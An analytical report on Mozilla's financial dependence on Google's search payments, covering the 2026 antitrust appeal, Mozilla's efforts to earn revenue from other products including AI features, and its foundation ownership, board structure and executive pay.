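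The precedents Mozilla cites may not fully support its argument. In the Microsoft case, one of the rejected remedies would have removed code from Windows, the monopolised product, so the same consumers would have borne the harm and received the benefit, whereas Mozilla is asking the court to protect people in a different market. But the appeals court in the Microsoft case gave considerable weight to the risk of harming consumers, and a remedy that closed one of three major browser engines would be an odd result for a law meant to promote competition.

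Mozilla answered the government with another brief in early August 2026. Mozilla warned that it might have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", as quoted by MediaPost. According to MLex's *Mozilla says US court got it right against Google* (2026), it also argued that Mehta's remedies as a whole had "effectively redressed the competitive effects of Google's conduct".

That went further than its position in 2025, when Mozilla had wanted special treatment for independent browsers. It was now defending a ruling that lets Google pay Apple and Samsung too. The change may partly reflect the question on appeal, which is whether Mehta was right to refuse the ban the government wanted. Mozilla still differed from Google in one way. It praised a set of remedies that includes data sharing, while Google was asking the same court to strike down the data sharing.

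Other groups took the government's side. The American Antitrust Institute (2026) filed a brief on 4 August asking the court to uphold part of the decision and reverse part of it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute published a brief from eight economists, lawyers and technologists that backed the government's appeal and called for stronger remedies. A third brief, announced in Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Urges Appeals Court to Restore Competition in Search*, argued for a ban on payments for default placement. The states warned in their brief that without such a ban, Google could buy "tomorrow's defaults" with what it had gained illegally (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

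### What the appeal could change for Mozilla

In October, Google again argued that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The government and Google asked the court to give the appeals priority and hear them as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not scheduled the argument when the government filed its final brief on 21 October.

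A government victory would not immediately end Google's payments to Mozilla. The government has asked the appeals court to cancel Mehta's refusal and send the question back for him to reconsider under the correct legal test. Mehta would then have to decide what it takes to restore competition in search.

In a footnote to its brief, the government accepts that if both a partial and a complete ban would be effective, the judge could at that stage consider which does less harm to others. Mozilla could then renew its request for an exemption. It could cite Mehta's finding that the independent browsers' contracts had a negligible effect, and the estimate by Chipty, the government side's economist, that banning payments to those browsers would move only 0.6% of Google's market share. The government's argument for a ban focuses on Apple and does not discuss Firefox separately.

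If Google wins instead, it could be free of the whole judgment, including the one-year limit on default contracts. Mozilla could then sign a long contract again, but it would lose the rule that lets it give other search engines a place in Firefox without risking all of Google's payments.

### Self-interest, belief in engine diversity, or both

The positions that the three sides have taken help separate Mozilla's interests from Google's.

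| Question | Google | Mozilla | The government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Google break the law? | No | No position on the wider case | Yes |
| Was the Firefox contract exclusive? | No | No | Yes |
| Should a ban stop Google paying for defaults? | No | Not for independent browsers (2025); no (2026) | Yes |
| Should Google share search data with rivals? | No | Accepts it, with privacy protections | Yes |

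Mozilla objected to the parts of the case that affected its own income or reputation, as one would expect if it were acting in its own interest. It did not oppose data sharing or defend Google's other contracts from the start, as it probably would have if it were simply acting for Google. Self-interest also explains why it supported choice screens for browsers but opposed them for search engines.

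A sincere belief in having several browser engines explains other parts of the record better than the dependence on Google does. Maintaining an engine is expensive, and Mozilla could have built its browser on Google's, as Microsoft did, and still sold the default search placement. Instead, it kept its own engine, Gecko, for years when no court was examining its deal with Google. Keeping Gecko also made some commercial sense if Mozilla's study is right that many people choose Firefox because it is not built on Chromium, but a company interested only in income would surely have given serious thought to the savings from switching.

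The engine argument does not explain why Mozilla would dispute whether its contract was exclusive, except as a way of protecting the payments. It is also hard to reconcile with the slides that Mozilla's board saw in 2014, which listed support for Google's dominance as a drawback of renewing. By 2025 Mozilla was telling the court that contracts like its own had almost no effect on competition. Firefox had a larger share of browser use in 2014, so both statements may have been accurate when Mozilla made them. Still, the drawback remained, and Mozilla was no longer the one pointing it out.

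Mozilla's advocacy on subjects unrelated to search payments suggests that its principles are more than a cover for its financial interests. In *Anti-hacking laws should not be used to lock up the open internet*, for example, Mozilla explained why it had joined digital-rights groups in a case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, and argued against stretching a US computer-crime law in ways that would restrict how people use the internet.

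Mozilla probably believed its argument about engines and also needed the money. The two motives cannot be separated in the search case, because Google's payments support both Gecko and the company. Mozilla's response to a proposal that ended those payments but funded Gecko from another source would be a better test.

Even if Mozilla was wholly sincere, its dependence on Google shaped its position. The payment ban threatened Mozilla's browser engine, Gecko, only because Google's payments funded it. With another source of income, Mozilla could have defended a third browser engine and still supported the ban.

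## Why did other products not replace Google's money?

Mozilla's subscriptions, advertising and other sales brought in about $67 million in 2024, less than a seventh of what Google paid. Mozilla closed several products within a few years of buying or launching them. A search default makes money from users who pay nothing and barely notice it, and Mozilla has found nothing else that works as well. Its current plan centres on AI, where it pays its suppliers but has not yet decided how to earn money.

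### What Mozilla tried to sell

In February 2017 Mozilla bought Pocket, a service for saving and organising web pages. Eight years later it announced that the service would end in July 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Mozilla Corporation*. In May 2023, as part of a push into generative AI, it also bought Fakespot, which identifies fake product reviews.

Mozilla also developed privacy and security products. Mozilla VPN hides a user's location, Firefox Relay masks email addresses and phone numbers, and Mozilla Monitor warns people when their personal information is at risk. These products suit Mozilla's mission better than advertising does, because customers pay for privacy directly and Mozilla does not need to learn more about them to earn more.

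Two other projects, the social networking venture Mozilla Social and the virtual reality product Hubs, were further from the browser. Muhlheim and Plohman list both among the investments that raised the Corporation's costs in 2023. Its revenue fell that year, and its operating profit dropped substantially. In early 2024 the Corporation gave up both projects because they did not fit its plans, and it trimmed spending on products related to Firefox. It laid off about 60 people that year.

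Mozilla was still starting new products, though. In 2024 it launched Solo, which let people build and publish a website without technical skills. OpenNET's *Mozilla сворачивает проект Solo* (2026) reported that Solo had about 54,000 users when Mozilla decided to stop hosting their sites on 30 November 2026. If each user had paid $100 a year, a price chosen only for illustration, Solo would have earned $5.4 million a year, or about 1% of Google's payment in 2024.

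Advertising looked more promising because Mozilla already had an audience. It sells display ads on Firefox's new tab page, and these had slightly reduced its dependence on search. But Muhlheim and Plohman report that this advertising declined in 2023 because Mozilla relied too heavily on a few industries that had a weak second half of the year.

In mid-2024 the Corporation adopted a plan that made advertising a priority again. It hoped to sell privacy-protecting advertising through two businesses, Anonym and Mozilla Ads, and to build a source of income independent of search. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, presented advertising and open-source AI as the two areas for new investment, according to heise online's *New sources of revenue sought*. A year later Mozilla called its advertising "promising, but early".

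### What the products earned

The Mozilla Foundation's accounts report subscription and advertising revenue as a single total, so they don't show how many people pay for the VPN. The table compares that total with royalties, nearly all of which come from search. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the 2024 figure includes a small amount of other sales.

| Year | Subscriptions and advertising | For every $100 of royalties |
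|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 56.6 | $10.70 |
| 2022 | 75.7 | $14.80 |
| 2023 | 64.8 | $13.10 |
| 2024 | about 67 | $13.40 |

Revenue from subscriptions and advertising grew by a third in 2022, but Mozilla lost more than half of that gain in 2023 and recovered only a little of it in 2024. From 2021 to 2024, this revenue grew by about $10 million while royalties fell by $29 million, so it offset only about a third of the decline.

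Google paid Mozilla $486 million in 2024, or about $2.40 for each of Firefox's roughly 200 million monthly users. Everything else Mozilla sold brought in about 34 cents per user. Mozilla receives Google's money without having to persuade anyone to buy anything. To raise the same amount from a subscription at $5 a month, it would need 8.1 million subscribers, or one Firefox user in 25, and it would still have to pay to run the service.

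### Why income held up as Firefox lost ground

Firefox had more than 25% of browser use in 2011, by StatCounter's count of page views. Its share on desktop computers worldwide fell by more than a third in one year, from 5.88% in May 2025 to 3.79% in May 2026, according to TechSpot's *Firefox has an ambitious new roadmap* (2026). The 2011 figure may not cover exactly the same devices, so it may not be directly comparable with the later two.

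That does not necessarily mean that a third of Firefox's users left, because its share of page views also falls when people using other browsers load more pages. TechSpot reported in a headline that Firefox was losing millions of users a month, but Mozilla gave a figure of about 200 million monthly users both in its report for 2025 and in October 2026. However, Mozilla's June 2025 strategy document put the number at 145 million, perhaps because that figure excludes phones.

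Royalties fell by less than 6% between 2021 and 2024. More searches per person, higher advertising prices or a better revenue share from Google could each have offset a loss of users. Mozilla publishes neither the prices nor its share, but Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, said in August 2026 that searches per person had so far gone up, despite the arrival of generative AI.

Investment income also supported total revenue. Until the end of 2022, Mozilla kept its savings only in bonds and similar investments that it could sell quickly. Muhlheim and Plohman explain that it then changed its policy to aim for growth above inflation. This change, together with good markets, did more to diversify Mozilla's income than any product has.

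Firefox's share fell sharply after the 2024 accounts, so those accounts provide little reassurance about the effects of that fall. In December 2025, when it announced its new chief executive, Mozilla reported that mobile use of Firefox had risen 13% in a year. That growth may not help much, because most of the Corporation's US revenue comes from desktop search.

### How other income strains the mission

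Search advertising needs little tracking, so it is a fairly good fit for a company that promises privacy. Most alternatives require Mozilla to show people more advertisements or make more use of their data.

Mozilla is considering more advertisements on Firefox's new tab page. *Firefox considers bringing multi-language news and sponsored stories to New Tab Page* (Cubbins, 2026) reported that Mozilla surveyed users in October 2026 about showing news in several languages and more sponsored content there. The plans would not change Firefox's privacy controls. But whether or not it tracks users, a company that sells this space has a reason to fill more of it and to exempt it from ad blocking. Mozilla's ad blocker for the iPhone already does not block sponsored links on that page.

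The pressure to use more data comes mainly from AI. In its strategy for 2026 to 2028, Mozilla (2025) observed that AI turns user data from something to protect into "something essential to make valuable products". It concluded that it needed a responsible approach to data, and listed the tension between privacy and data use as a threat. One idea was to become a "Trusted Data Hub", which would let independent developers use data from people who consent. Mozilla planned to test this with Flower, a company it has invested in, whose technology trains AI while keeping users' data private.

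Firefox already has a small version of the same trade-off. Its AI assistant, Smart Window, can keep "memories" drawn from a person's browsing history and use them to tailor its answers. These memories make the browser more useful to that person, but they are also the kind of record that Firefox's tracking protection is meant to keep from advertisers.

Mozilla's answer is to give users control. Fast Company Middle East's *Mozilla is bringing AI to Firefox* reports that people see Smart Window only if they opt in, and can delete its memories or switch off every AI feature. Mozilla does not keep transcripts of their chats or train models on them unless they join a specific programme. These protections are substantial, and a company that wanted the data for advertising would be unlikely to offer them. They also limit how Mozilla can make money from Smart Window, which is presumably one reason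 it has not yet decided how to do so.

Some critics object to the AI strategy itself. Taggart Tech, a personal blog, argued that "Mozilla has had a conversion experience, while its core audience has not", and called the company's goals disconnected from reality. Others want Mozilla to spend its money only on the browser. Mozilla replied to such concerns in *Rewiring Mozilla*, a public summary of the strategy. It promised that the ordinary versions of Firefox and Thunderbird would remain its biggest investments and would never force anyone to use AI.

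Its budget supports the first part of that promise. Mozilla planned to spend roughly $650 million in 2026, about 80% of it on core products such as Firefox and Thunderbird. The other 20%, about $130 million, was for AI, including grants and investments in start-ups. That is nearly twice what subscriptions and advertising earned in 2024, so search income and savings have to pay for much of Mozilla's effort to depend less on search.

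### The revenue targets for 2028

Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, who has led the Corporation through the start of this plan, joined Mozilla in 2024 to run Firefox after working at the property company Roofstock, and became chief executive in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Mozilla Elevates Firefox Boss to CEO as Company Adapts to AI Era* (2025) reports that the interim chief executive, Laura Chambers, returned to the Corporation's board, where Surman also sits. Since June 2026 a new non-profit, Mozilla.org, has overseen strategy and investment for the whole group. Morrison Foerster (2026), the law firm that advised on its creation, says Mozilla.org also allocates resources and manages the brand.

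Under the strategy, Mozilla measures success by both mission and money, which it calls a double bottom line. It wants every operating organisation in the group to have at least one leading AI product that advances the Manifesto, up from 40% in 2025. The main financial target is 20% annual growth in non-search revenue. Mozilla also wants at least three of its organisations to earn more than $25 million a year from outside the group, up from one in 2025.

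Mozilla put its non-search revenue for 2025 at about $90 million, excluding returns on investments. This figure is broader than the $67 million for 2024 because it also includes the Foundation's donations and grants and all of Thunderbird's income. Those sources brought in at least $16.4 million in 2023, and people gave much of that money for purposes other than building Firefox.

At 20% growth a year, $90 million would become about $156 million in 2028, a third of the $486 million Google paid in 2024. If the same growth continued, it would reach $486 million in 2035. Mozilla would therefore still depend on search even if its three-year plan succeeded completely. The 20% target also looks ambitious, since sales of subscriptions and advertising grew by about 6% a year on average between 2021 and 2024.

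The plan would still be worth carrying out. An extra $66 million a year would cover about a sixth of the deficit Mozilla would face if Google stopped paying, giving it somewhat more time to adjust. It would also make Mozilla slightly less dependent on Google at each yearly renewal.

Under weaknesses, Mozilla's own strategy lists "overreliance on search", few staff with AI experience, and, in an entry that ends with the word "Slow", a "mixed track record" of turning ideas into results.

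The strategy also warns that "search is collapsing as people turn to generative AI", which would probably cause a sharp decline in search advertising. Mozilla could then lose much of its income even if Google kept renewing the contract. A year later, however, Varma said that searches per person were still rising. People can ask chatbots more questions and still search more, at least for a time, so search may decline more slowly than the strategy suggests.

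### Smart Window and the companies behind it

Smart Window is Mozilla's main attempt to prepare Firefox for that change. An AI assistant in a panel beside the web page can summarise the page, compare open tabs and answer questions. Smart Window was still in beta in August 2026, when *Firefox Smart Window adds AI web search, automatic tab groups, and more* (Mendes, 2026) described its new features, and Mozilla was introducing it in the United States and Canada.

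A user might ask the assistant which of two cameras has better reviews. If the assistant needs information from the web, its AI model writes a search query, and Firefox sends it to Exa, which runs a search engine for AI systems. Exa searches its own index, which it built by repeatedly visiting more than 500 billion web addresses. The model then uses the results to write an answer with links to the sources.

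Mozilla can earn money from an ordinary search, but it has to pay to answer a question in Smart Window. Fast Company Middle East reports that Mozilla pays Exa, and running the model also costs money. Mozilla's *Model choices in Smart Window* explains that each user has a daily limit, and that the company considers the cost of running a model before offering it. When a user asks the assistant a question instead of using the search box, Mozilla could therefore lose search income and pay fees as well.

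Varma said it was "too early" to choose how Mozilla would make money from AI, and expected that a feature people valued would offer plenty of ways to do so. The strategy mentions subscriptions and partnerships, both of which are possible. For now, though, Smart Window is an expense that Google's payments help to cover.

Users can choose among three models, made by Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, or connect another, including one that runs on their own computer. Google is therefore a supplier to Firefox as well as its main customer. But Mozilla can replace any of the three models far more easily than Google's search payments, because it reserves the right to add and remove models at any time and users can switch between them.

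Mozilla's *Firefox and Exa* presents this use of partners as a principle. Many technology companies want to own the browser, the search engine and the AI model, while Mozilla wants people to be able to combine parts from different companies. Mozilla also has a practical reason to use partners. Enzor-DeMeo told Axios that Mozilla did not have the resources for its own search engine, according to heise online's *Mozilla Reorganizes Firefox Leadership and Focuses on AI*. Rijo concluded from the partnerships of August 2026 that Mozilla had decided to buy capabilities it lacked, and quoted Enzor-DeMeo's explanation that "partnerships get us down the road faster".

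Mozilla has also added Startpage and the AI search company Perplexity as search partners. Neither is Firefox's default, and the Yahoo years suggest that a search engine must be popular with Firefox's users, as well as available to them, to bring in much money.

### Selling to institutions and developers

Mozilla's newest product is aimed at customers used to paying for software. On 12 October 2026 it launched Firefox Enterprise, which combines the browser with a console for managing it across an organisation. Mozilla's *Introducing Firefox Enterprise* (2026) explains that customers can run the console on their own computers, set rules for how data moves through the browser, and control the use of AI. Mozilla is selling it first in France, Germany, Austria and Switzerland, where governments and regulated industries want to rely less on a few large technology companies.

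This is the first of Mozilla's recent products that customers might pay for because it runs on Gecko rather than Google's engine. A bank that worries about depending on Google's technology gains little by choosing another browser built on that engine. Most home users have no such worry, and they expect a browser to be free. Thousands of organisations already used Firefox before the launch, so Mozilla has potential customers, but they have been getting Firefox for free.

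An enterprise version of Thunderbird is also in development, and Mozilla planned to start selling secure email hosting under the name Thunderbird Pro in 2026.

Mozilla.ai makes open-source tools for developers. One of them, Any-LLM, lets a program use AI models from different companies through a single interface, so developers can switch suppliers without rewriting their programs. Another, llamafile, makes it easy to run a model on an ordinary computer. Muhlheim and Plohman said Mozilla.ai had no revenue yet. In its 2025 strategy, Mozilla asked Mozilla.ai to look for ways to earn some, and admitted that Mozilla had "yet to become a player in its own right in open source AI".

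Mozilla Data Collective, a smaller venture that provides a platform for sharing AI training data, has made some progress. It has datasets in more than 450 languages, and in September it announced that it had raised $5 million and passed its target for annualised revenue (Mozilla Data Collective, 2026). It would still have to grow enormously to affect the whole group's finances.

### Too comfortable, or nothing comparable to sell?

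One explanation for Mozilla's failure to diversify is that Google's money made it comfortable. A company that receives about half a billion dollars a year can survive a failed product, so its managers do not have to fix the product quickly or choose carefully among ideas. The other explanation is that a browser maker committed to privacy could enter no other market nearly as profitable as search.

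Mozilla's savings support the first explanation. According to the Mozilla Foundation's accounts, its net assets grew by $493 million, from $843 million at the end of 2020 to $1.336 billion at the end of 2023. That increase was two and a half times what subscriptions and advertising earned in those three years. Mozilla could have bought or built far larger businesses. By comparison, Exa, which now supplies Firefox with a service that Mozilla does not have, raised $250 million in a single funding round in 2026.

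Mozilla did not make growth in non-search revenue a main measure of success until its 2025 strategy, twenty years after search had begun to supply nearly all its income. By then, a court had found Google's search monopoly illegal, and generative AI threatened the search business as a whole.

But a cautious company might have saved the same money because it depended on one customer. Mozilla also kept trying other products. It bought Pocket in 2017, and in mid-2021 it began planning a wider transformation, even though it had recently extended its contract with Google and was under little immediate pressure. The larger problem was that its attempts in those years, from virtual reality to website building, were small and unrelated, and few made much use of Firefox's large audience.

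The browser market supports the second explanation. Google, Apple and Microsoft give their browsers away and pay for them from other businesses, so Mozilla cannot charge for an ordinary browser. It could not afford a search engine, and its promises on privacy rule out the most intrusive kinds of advertising. Newcomers with more money have also struggled. OpenAI launched the ChatGPT Atlas browser in 2025 but later discontinued it and moved its web features into ChatGPT.

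This explains why no product matched Google's payments, but not why all of them together earned so little. Even without another half-billion-dollar business, Mozilla would have been meaningfully safer with two or three products earning $50 million each. Other companies make money from VPNs, email hosting and software for institutions without giving up privacy, and Mozilla's own assessment of its execution suggests that it could have done better in such markets.

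The lack of a comparable market therefore better explains why Mozilla still depends on Google, though the comfort of Google's money probably explains some of the delay and lack of focus in Mozilla's search for smaller sources of income. The next few years should help show how much each mattered. Google's contracts now last only a year, so Mozilla has much less reason to feel secure. If sales of its other products grow quickly under that pressure, comfort was a larger part of the problem than it now appears.

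## What did ownership by a foundation protect, and what did it leave open?

Because a non-profit owns the Corporation, no rival has been able to buy it and no investor has taken its profits. Gecko has probably lasted longer than it would have if shareholders had owned the company. But this ownership did little to restrain Mozilla's leaders. Baker, who chaired the Foundation and for about three years also ran the Corporation, earned just under $1 million in 2014 and $6.9 million in 2022. Firefox lost market share over those years, and nobody outside Mozilla could vote on her pay. The reliance on Google is a separate problem, because a shareholder-owned browser company with the same contract would have been just as exposed.

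### What shareholders would probably have done differently

Investors who owned the Corporation would have had good reasons to sell it or list it on a stock exchange in the early 2010s, when Firefox was widely used and the group was earning large surpluses. The most eager buyer would probably have been a company that wanted Firefox's users for its own search engine or operating system, and Firefox would then have stopped being an alternative to such companies. Mozilla knew what a change of owner could do, and its contract with Yahoo protected it if Yahoo was sold.

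Mozilla has promised that it "will always remain non-profit owned and controlled". In June 2026 the Foundation transferred its companies and trademarks to Mozilla.org, a new non-profit that coordinates the group. The Foundation appoints most of Mozilla.org's directors, so it keeps ultimate control. The transfer was consistent with the promise, but users and contributors had no vote on it.

Outside shareholders could also have asked for much of Mozilla's surplus as dividends. From 2022 to 2024, the group took in $417 million more than it spent, before tax. It kept its reserves and reports no debt. Most of the money stays in the companies rather than the Foundation, which had total assets of only $123 million at the end of 2024, according to the tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Mozilla Foundation*. A cautious family owner might also have saved, because Mozilla relies on one customer,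 but a buyer who had borrowed heavily to acquire the company would probably have needed the cash.

Gecko, Firefox's browser engine, is the best argument for foundation ownership. A profit-seeking owner could have moved Firefox to Google's engine, as shareholder-owned Microsoft did with its own browser. Google and Apple kept their engines, but those engines support much larger businesses, while the Corporation has little besides the browser. The Foundation left Gecko in place but did not pay for it. Mozilla credits search partnerships with sustaining Firefox.

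Foundation ownership mattered less for keeping the code open. Netscape, a commercial company, released the code five years before the Foundation existed, and Google also develops its own engine as open source. A profit-seeking owner would more likely have cut the work that Mozilla gives away with no prospect of a return. One example is Common Voice, an open collection of recorded speech in more than 300 languages, to which Mozilla says 750,000 people have contributed. Another is the lawsuit over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Mozilla was the named plaintiff against the US communications regulator. The lawsuit failed to restore the federal rules, but the 2019 decision left states free to make their own.

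Foundation ownership did not protect this kind of work when the Corporation cut spending. In 2020 the Corporation announced layoffs of 250 people, a quarter of its staff. The blog post *Firefox usage is down 85% despite Mozilla's top exec pay going up* lists MDN, a widely used reference on web standards, and work on the compiler for the Rust programming language among the cuts. Mozilla had ample savings to keep both for some time. An ordinary owner might have cut them sooner, or never paid for them at all, but the Foundation's ownership left the decision to the managers who had to balance the Corporation's budget.

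### Brendan Eich's ten days as chief executive

The Foundation exercises its power over the Corporation by appointing its board. On 24 March 2014 the board made its most controversial appointment when it promoted Eich, Mozilla's co-founder and technology chief, to chief executive. Critics soon returned to his 2008 donation of $1,000 to the campaign for Proposition 8, the ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California. The Los Angeles Times had reported the donation in 2012, but it mattered more once Eich was to lead the company. MPR News' *Mozilla CEO resigns after furor over gay rights* (2014) reported that the promotion infuriated many employees and users.

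CREDO, a mobile phone company that supports activism, launched a petition for Eich's resignation on 30 March. The next day the dating site OkCupid asked its users to boycott Mozilla and made its own site harder to reach from Firefox. Eich resigned on 3 April.

Mozilla's *FAQ on CEO Resignation* says that the board neither fired Eich nor asked him to resign, and that he declined its offer of another senior post. By Mozilla's count, fewer than ten employees had called for his resignation, and none of them reported to him. Eich said he resigned because he could not be an effective leader under the circumstances. In *Brendan Eich Steps Down as Mozilla CEO*, Baker apologised for responding too slowly and wrote that Mozilla had "failed to listen, to engage, and to be guided by our community".

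The Corporation's directors apparently disagreed about Eich before the public did. John Lilly, Ellen Siminoff and Gary Kovacs left the board around the time of his appointment, and the Wall Street Journal reported that they had objected to the choice. According to TechSpot's summary of that report, they were three of the six directors. They had reportedly wanted an outsider with experience of the mobile industry who could promote Firefox OS, Mozilla's operating system for phones. Lilly and Kovacs had both been chief executive of Mozilla, so their doubts would have carried weight.

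The Foundation denied that the departures were a protest, according to The Register's *Mozilla DENIES reported claims of board rift over new chief Eich* (2014). In its FAQ, Mozilla said that Kovacs and Siminoff had already planned to leave, and that Lilly had not resigned over Eich's beliefs. But the newspaper had written about Eich's skills, not his beliefs, so Lilly may still have left for the reason it gave.

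Foundation ownership made little visible difference to any of this. Two of the Foundation's seven directors in 2014 were Eich himself and Baker, the chair of the Corporation's board, so the Foundation was badly placed to judge his appointment independently. The people who made Eich's position impossible had no formal power over Mozilla. They could only stop using Firefox, criticise the company in public or persuade others to do so.

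### Pay at the top while Firefox shrank

Public criticism had much less effect on pay. Most US charities must file a tax return, Form 990, that lists what their leaders earn from the charity and from related companies. The table shows Baker's pay, all of which came from the Corporation, beside the donations and grants the Foundation received, both in millions of dollars.

| Year | Baker's pay | Donations and grants to the Foundation |
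|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.0 | 12.6 |
| 2016 | 1.1 | 12.5 |
| 2017 | 2.3 | 9.8 |
| 2019 | 3.0 | 11.7 |
| 2020 | 2.7 | 9.6 |
| 2021 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 2023 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| 2024 | 6.1 | 6.5 |

Baker earned $38.3 million from 2014 through 2024. Her pay more than doubled in 2017, when she was executive chair and someone else was chief executive. It doubled again in 2021, the year after the Corporation announced the 250 layoffs. Donors did not pay her salary, but by 2024 Baker, who chaired the Foundation, was earning almost as much as all its donors gave.

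In 2020, before the largest increases, the blog post about the layoffs contrasted a 400% rise in top executive pay with an 85% fall in Firefox's use. The pay was too small to explain the decline, since even the $6.9 million of 2022 was only about 1.6% of the group's expenses. The better question is what the board was rewarding.

*Building a team to fix the internet*, written by members of Mozilla's board, explains how the Corporation sets its executives' pay. The Corporation aims for the 75th percentile of a blend weighted 70% to mid-sized technology companies and 30% to non-profits. Mozilla estimates that this puts its executives at about the 60th percentile of the technology industry. Rival employers also offer shares, but the Corporation can reward performance only in cash.

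The point about cash is fair, because Mozilla's pay figures look higher when compared with salaries that leave out shares. But shares lose value when a company declines, so a chief executive with a large holding would have become poorer as Firefox lost users, whereas cash pay falls only if directors reduce it. The defence also relies on what other companies pay, and Mozilla did not explain how the fall in Firefox's use had affected the amounts it paid.

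The Foundation compares its executives' pay only partly with pay at technology companies, giving non-profits 70% of the weight. The executives' pay also rose steeply. Surman, then the Foundation's president and executive director, earned $344,000 in 2022 and $662,000 in 2023.

These figures are public because Baker held office in the Foundation. ProPublica's lists do not include Chris Beard, who ran the Corporation for several years from 2014, or Laura Chambers, who ran it from 2024 to 2025, neither of whom was a Foundation director. Now that different people lead the two organisations, outsiders may find it harder to learn what the Corporation's chief executive earns.

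### Baker's two jobs, and the boards that followed

Baker was both chair of the Foundation and chief executive of the Corporation, which weakened the Foundation's supervision of the Corporation. As chair, she helped choose the Corporation's directors, who were responsible for her pay as chief executive. She may well have stayed out of decisions about her own salary, but directors who wanted to challenge it would still have been challenging someone with a say in whether they kept their seats.

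The Corporation's directors also had more income to lose than the Foundation directors who supervised them. Mozilla paid Corporation directors $200,000 a year and Foundation directors a base of $25,000, plus a little more for committee work. Until 2021, Foundation directors had generally served unpaid.

In February 2024 Baker stepped down as the Corporation's chief executive, and Chambers, one of its directors, replaced her. Brady (2024) reported in *Mozilla names new CEO as it doubles down on data privacy* that Baker would focus on AI and internet safety as the Foundation's chair. Thurrott's *Mitchell Baker Steps Down as Mozilla CEO* quotes her as saying that running the business and overseeing the wider mission both needed "dedicated full-time leadership". Critics could have made the same argument ever since she combined the roles. The Corporation still paid her $6.1 million for 2024, although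 she led it for less than six weeks that year. Some of that may have been a reward for earlier work.

Baker left both boards in 2025, and Mozilla appointed a separate chair for each. Nicole Wong became chair of the Foundation, and Kerry Cooper, a former retail executive, became chair of the Corporation. Wong had been a senior lawyer at Google, but had since worked at Twitter and in the Obama administration, and had spent eight years on the Foundation's board.

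The boards had begun to change before that. The Foundation added four directors in 2023, one more than it had planned. By the time Baker left, 40% of the 16 directors across Mozilla's boards had joined since 2022. None of the Foundation's five directors from August 2005 is on its board now.

New directors did not necessarily make the boards more independent of management. Mohamed Nanabhay left the Foundation's board in September 2022 and now runs Mozilla Ventures, which launched later that year. Amy Keating and Raffi Krikorian joined the board in 2023 and are now Mozilla's chief operating officer and chief technology officer. Chambers went from the Corporation's board to chief executive and then back to the board. All four knew Mozilla well, which is a good reason to hire them. But directors who might later want an executive job have a reason to stay on good terms with the executives they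 supervise.

The arrival of Mozilla.org has further increased the overlap in Mozilla's leadership. Mozilla's *Board* lists six voting directors of the Foundation. Five of them also sit on Mozilla.org's nine-member board, and the sixth, Surman, is Mozilla.org's president. The Foundation is supposed to supervise Mozilla.org by appointing most of its directors, but all six of the Foundation's own directors also help to run or govern Mozilla.org. Parent organisations and their subsidiaries commonly share directors, which makes it easier to follow one strategy but is less useful if that strategy goes wrong.

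The change also affects the Foundation's income. Mozilla.org now owns the trademarks that used to earn the Foundation a fee, and pays the Foundation an annual operating grant. The Foundation's programmes therefore depend on a yearly decision by Mozilla.org's board, although the Foundation's directors make up a majority of that board.

### What outsiders can do about it

The critic at hacktivis.me rightly complained that contributors have no vote, but also wrote that the Foundation "isn't community-based, it's just executives". The second half is an exaggeration, since Surman is the only Mozilla executive among the six voting directors. The others include an academic, a lawyer and a manager at a humanitarian charity.

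Mozilla answers such critics with openness. Mozilla Foundation's *Annual Reports and Financials* promises "full transparency and accountability to our community" and links to its bylaws, tax returns and audited accounts. Much of the criticism of Baker's pay relies on these documents. In September 2020 the Foundation also began to publish slides from board discussions of its programmes, going back to 2018, and said it would update them regularly. The board meets four times a year, but the newest slides on its page are from February 2024, before Baker left the board and Mozilla.org was created.

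Transparency lets outsiders object, but they cannot remove a director. Shareholders in an ordinary company can usually vote against directors or sell their shares to someone who will. That protection often fails, particularly at technology companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes. Investors therefore might not have kept Mozilla's pay down, and they might have closed Gecko.

The one power users have is to leave. It worked against Eich within days because the boycott was public and had a single demand. The much larger loss of users over the following decade put less pressure on the board, partly because Google kept paying. If users had paid the company directly, their departures would have reduced its revenue much sooner. Google's payments thus weakened one of the few checks that the legal structure had left.

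### Thunderbird, with the same owner and many small payers

Thunderbird, Mozilla's email program, belongs to the same non-profit group as Firefox but is funded mainly by user donations. Many people declared it dead in 2012. According to Mozilla, Thunderbird's annual revenue has grown from $700,000 to more than $12 million since 2017, and its staff has grown from a handful of contractors to more than 60 people.

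No single donor can threaten Thunderbird's funding the way Google could threaten Firefox's. Thunderbird's managers also have to keep the goodwill of its users, because their donations fund it. Mozilla says that Thunderbird has its own community governance model and that conversations with users have been central to its success. That is the company's own account, but the growth in donations suggests that many users are satisfied.

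Firefox cannot simply copy Thunderbird's reliance on donations. Thunderbird has about 20 million monthly users and takes in roughly 60 cents per user a year. If Firefox's 200 million users gave at the same rate, they would provide about $120 million a year, a fifth of what the whole Mozilla group spent in 2024. That would pay for a smaller organisation, but perhaps not for a browser engine that has to keep up with Google's and Apple's. Firefox users may also be less willing to give, since every computer comes with another free browser.

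### Separating the owner from the customer

Foundation ownership is hard to blame for the dependence on Google, because Thunderbird has grown under the same owner with money from many small payers. Shareholders would not have freed Firefox from its main customer, since the browser would still have been free to use and search would still have been the easiest way to earn money from it. Mozilla risks losing most of its income at once, and has to defend Google's payments in court, because it relies on search revenue.

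Because of its legal form, the Corporation cannot raise money by selling shares to the public, as a rival might do to pay for a search engine or an AI model. This has probably mattered little so far, since Mozilla has more than a billion dollars unspent. It could matter a great deal if Google stopped paying and Mozilla had to finance a new business quickly.

Mozilla's boards select their own members because of its legal form, or at least the version of it that Mozilla chose. The legal form also partly explains the high executive pay, because the Corporation had to pay in cash and no outside owner could object. Steady search income made both easier to sustain. Firefox lost users for other reasons, above all because Google, Apple and Microsoft install their own browsers on their devices.

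Mozilla could reform its boards without finding a new customer or getting Google's agreement. It could let contributors or users elect some of the Foundation's directors, bar directors from taking executive jobs for a few years after they leave the board, or publish the chief executive's pay even if the tax return doesn't require it.

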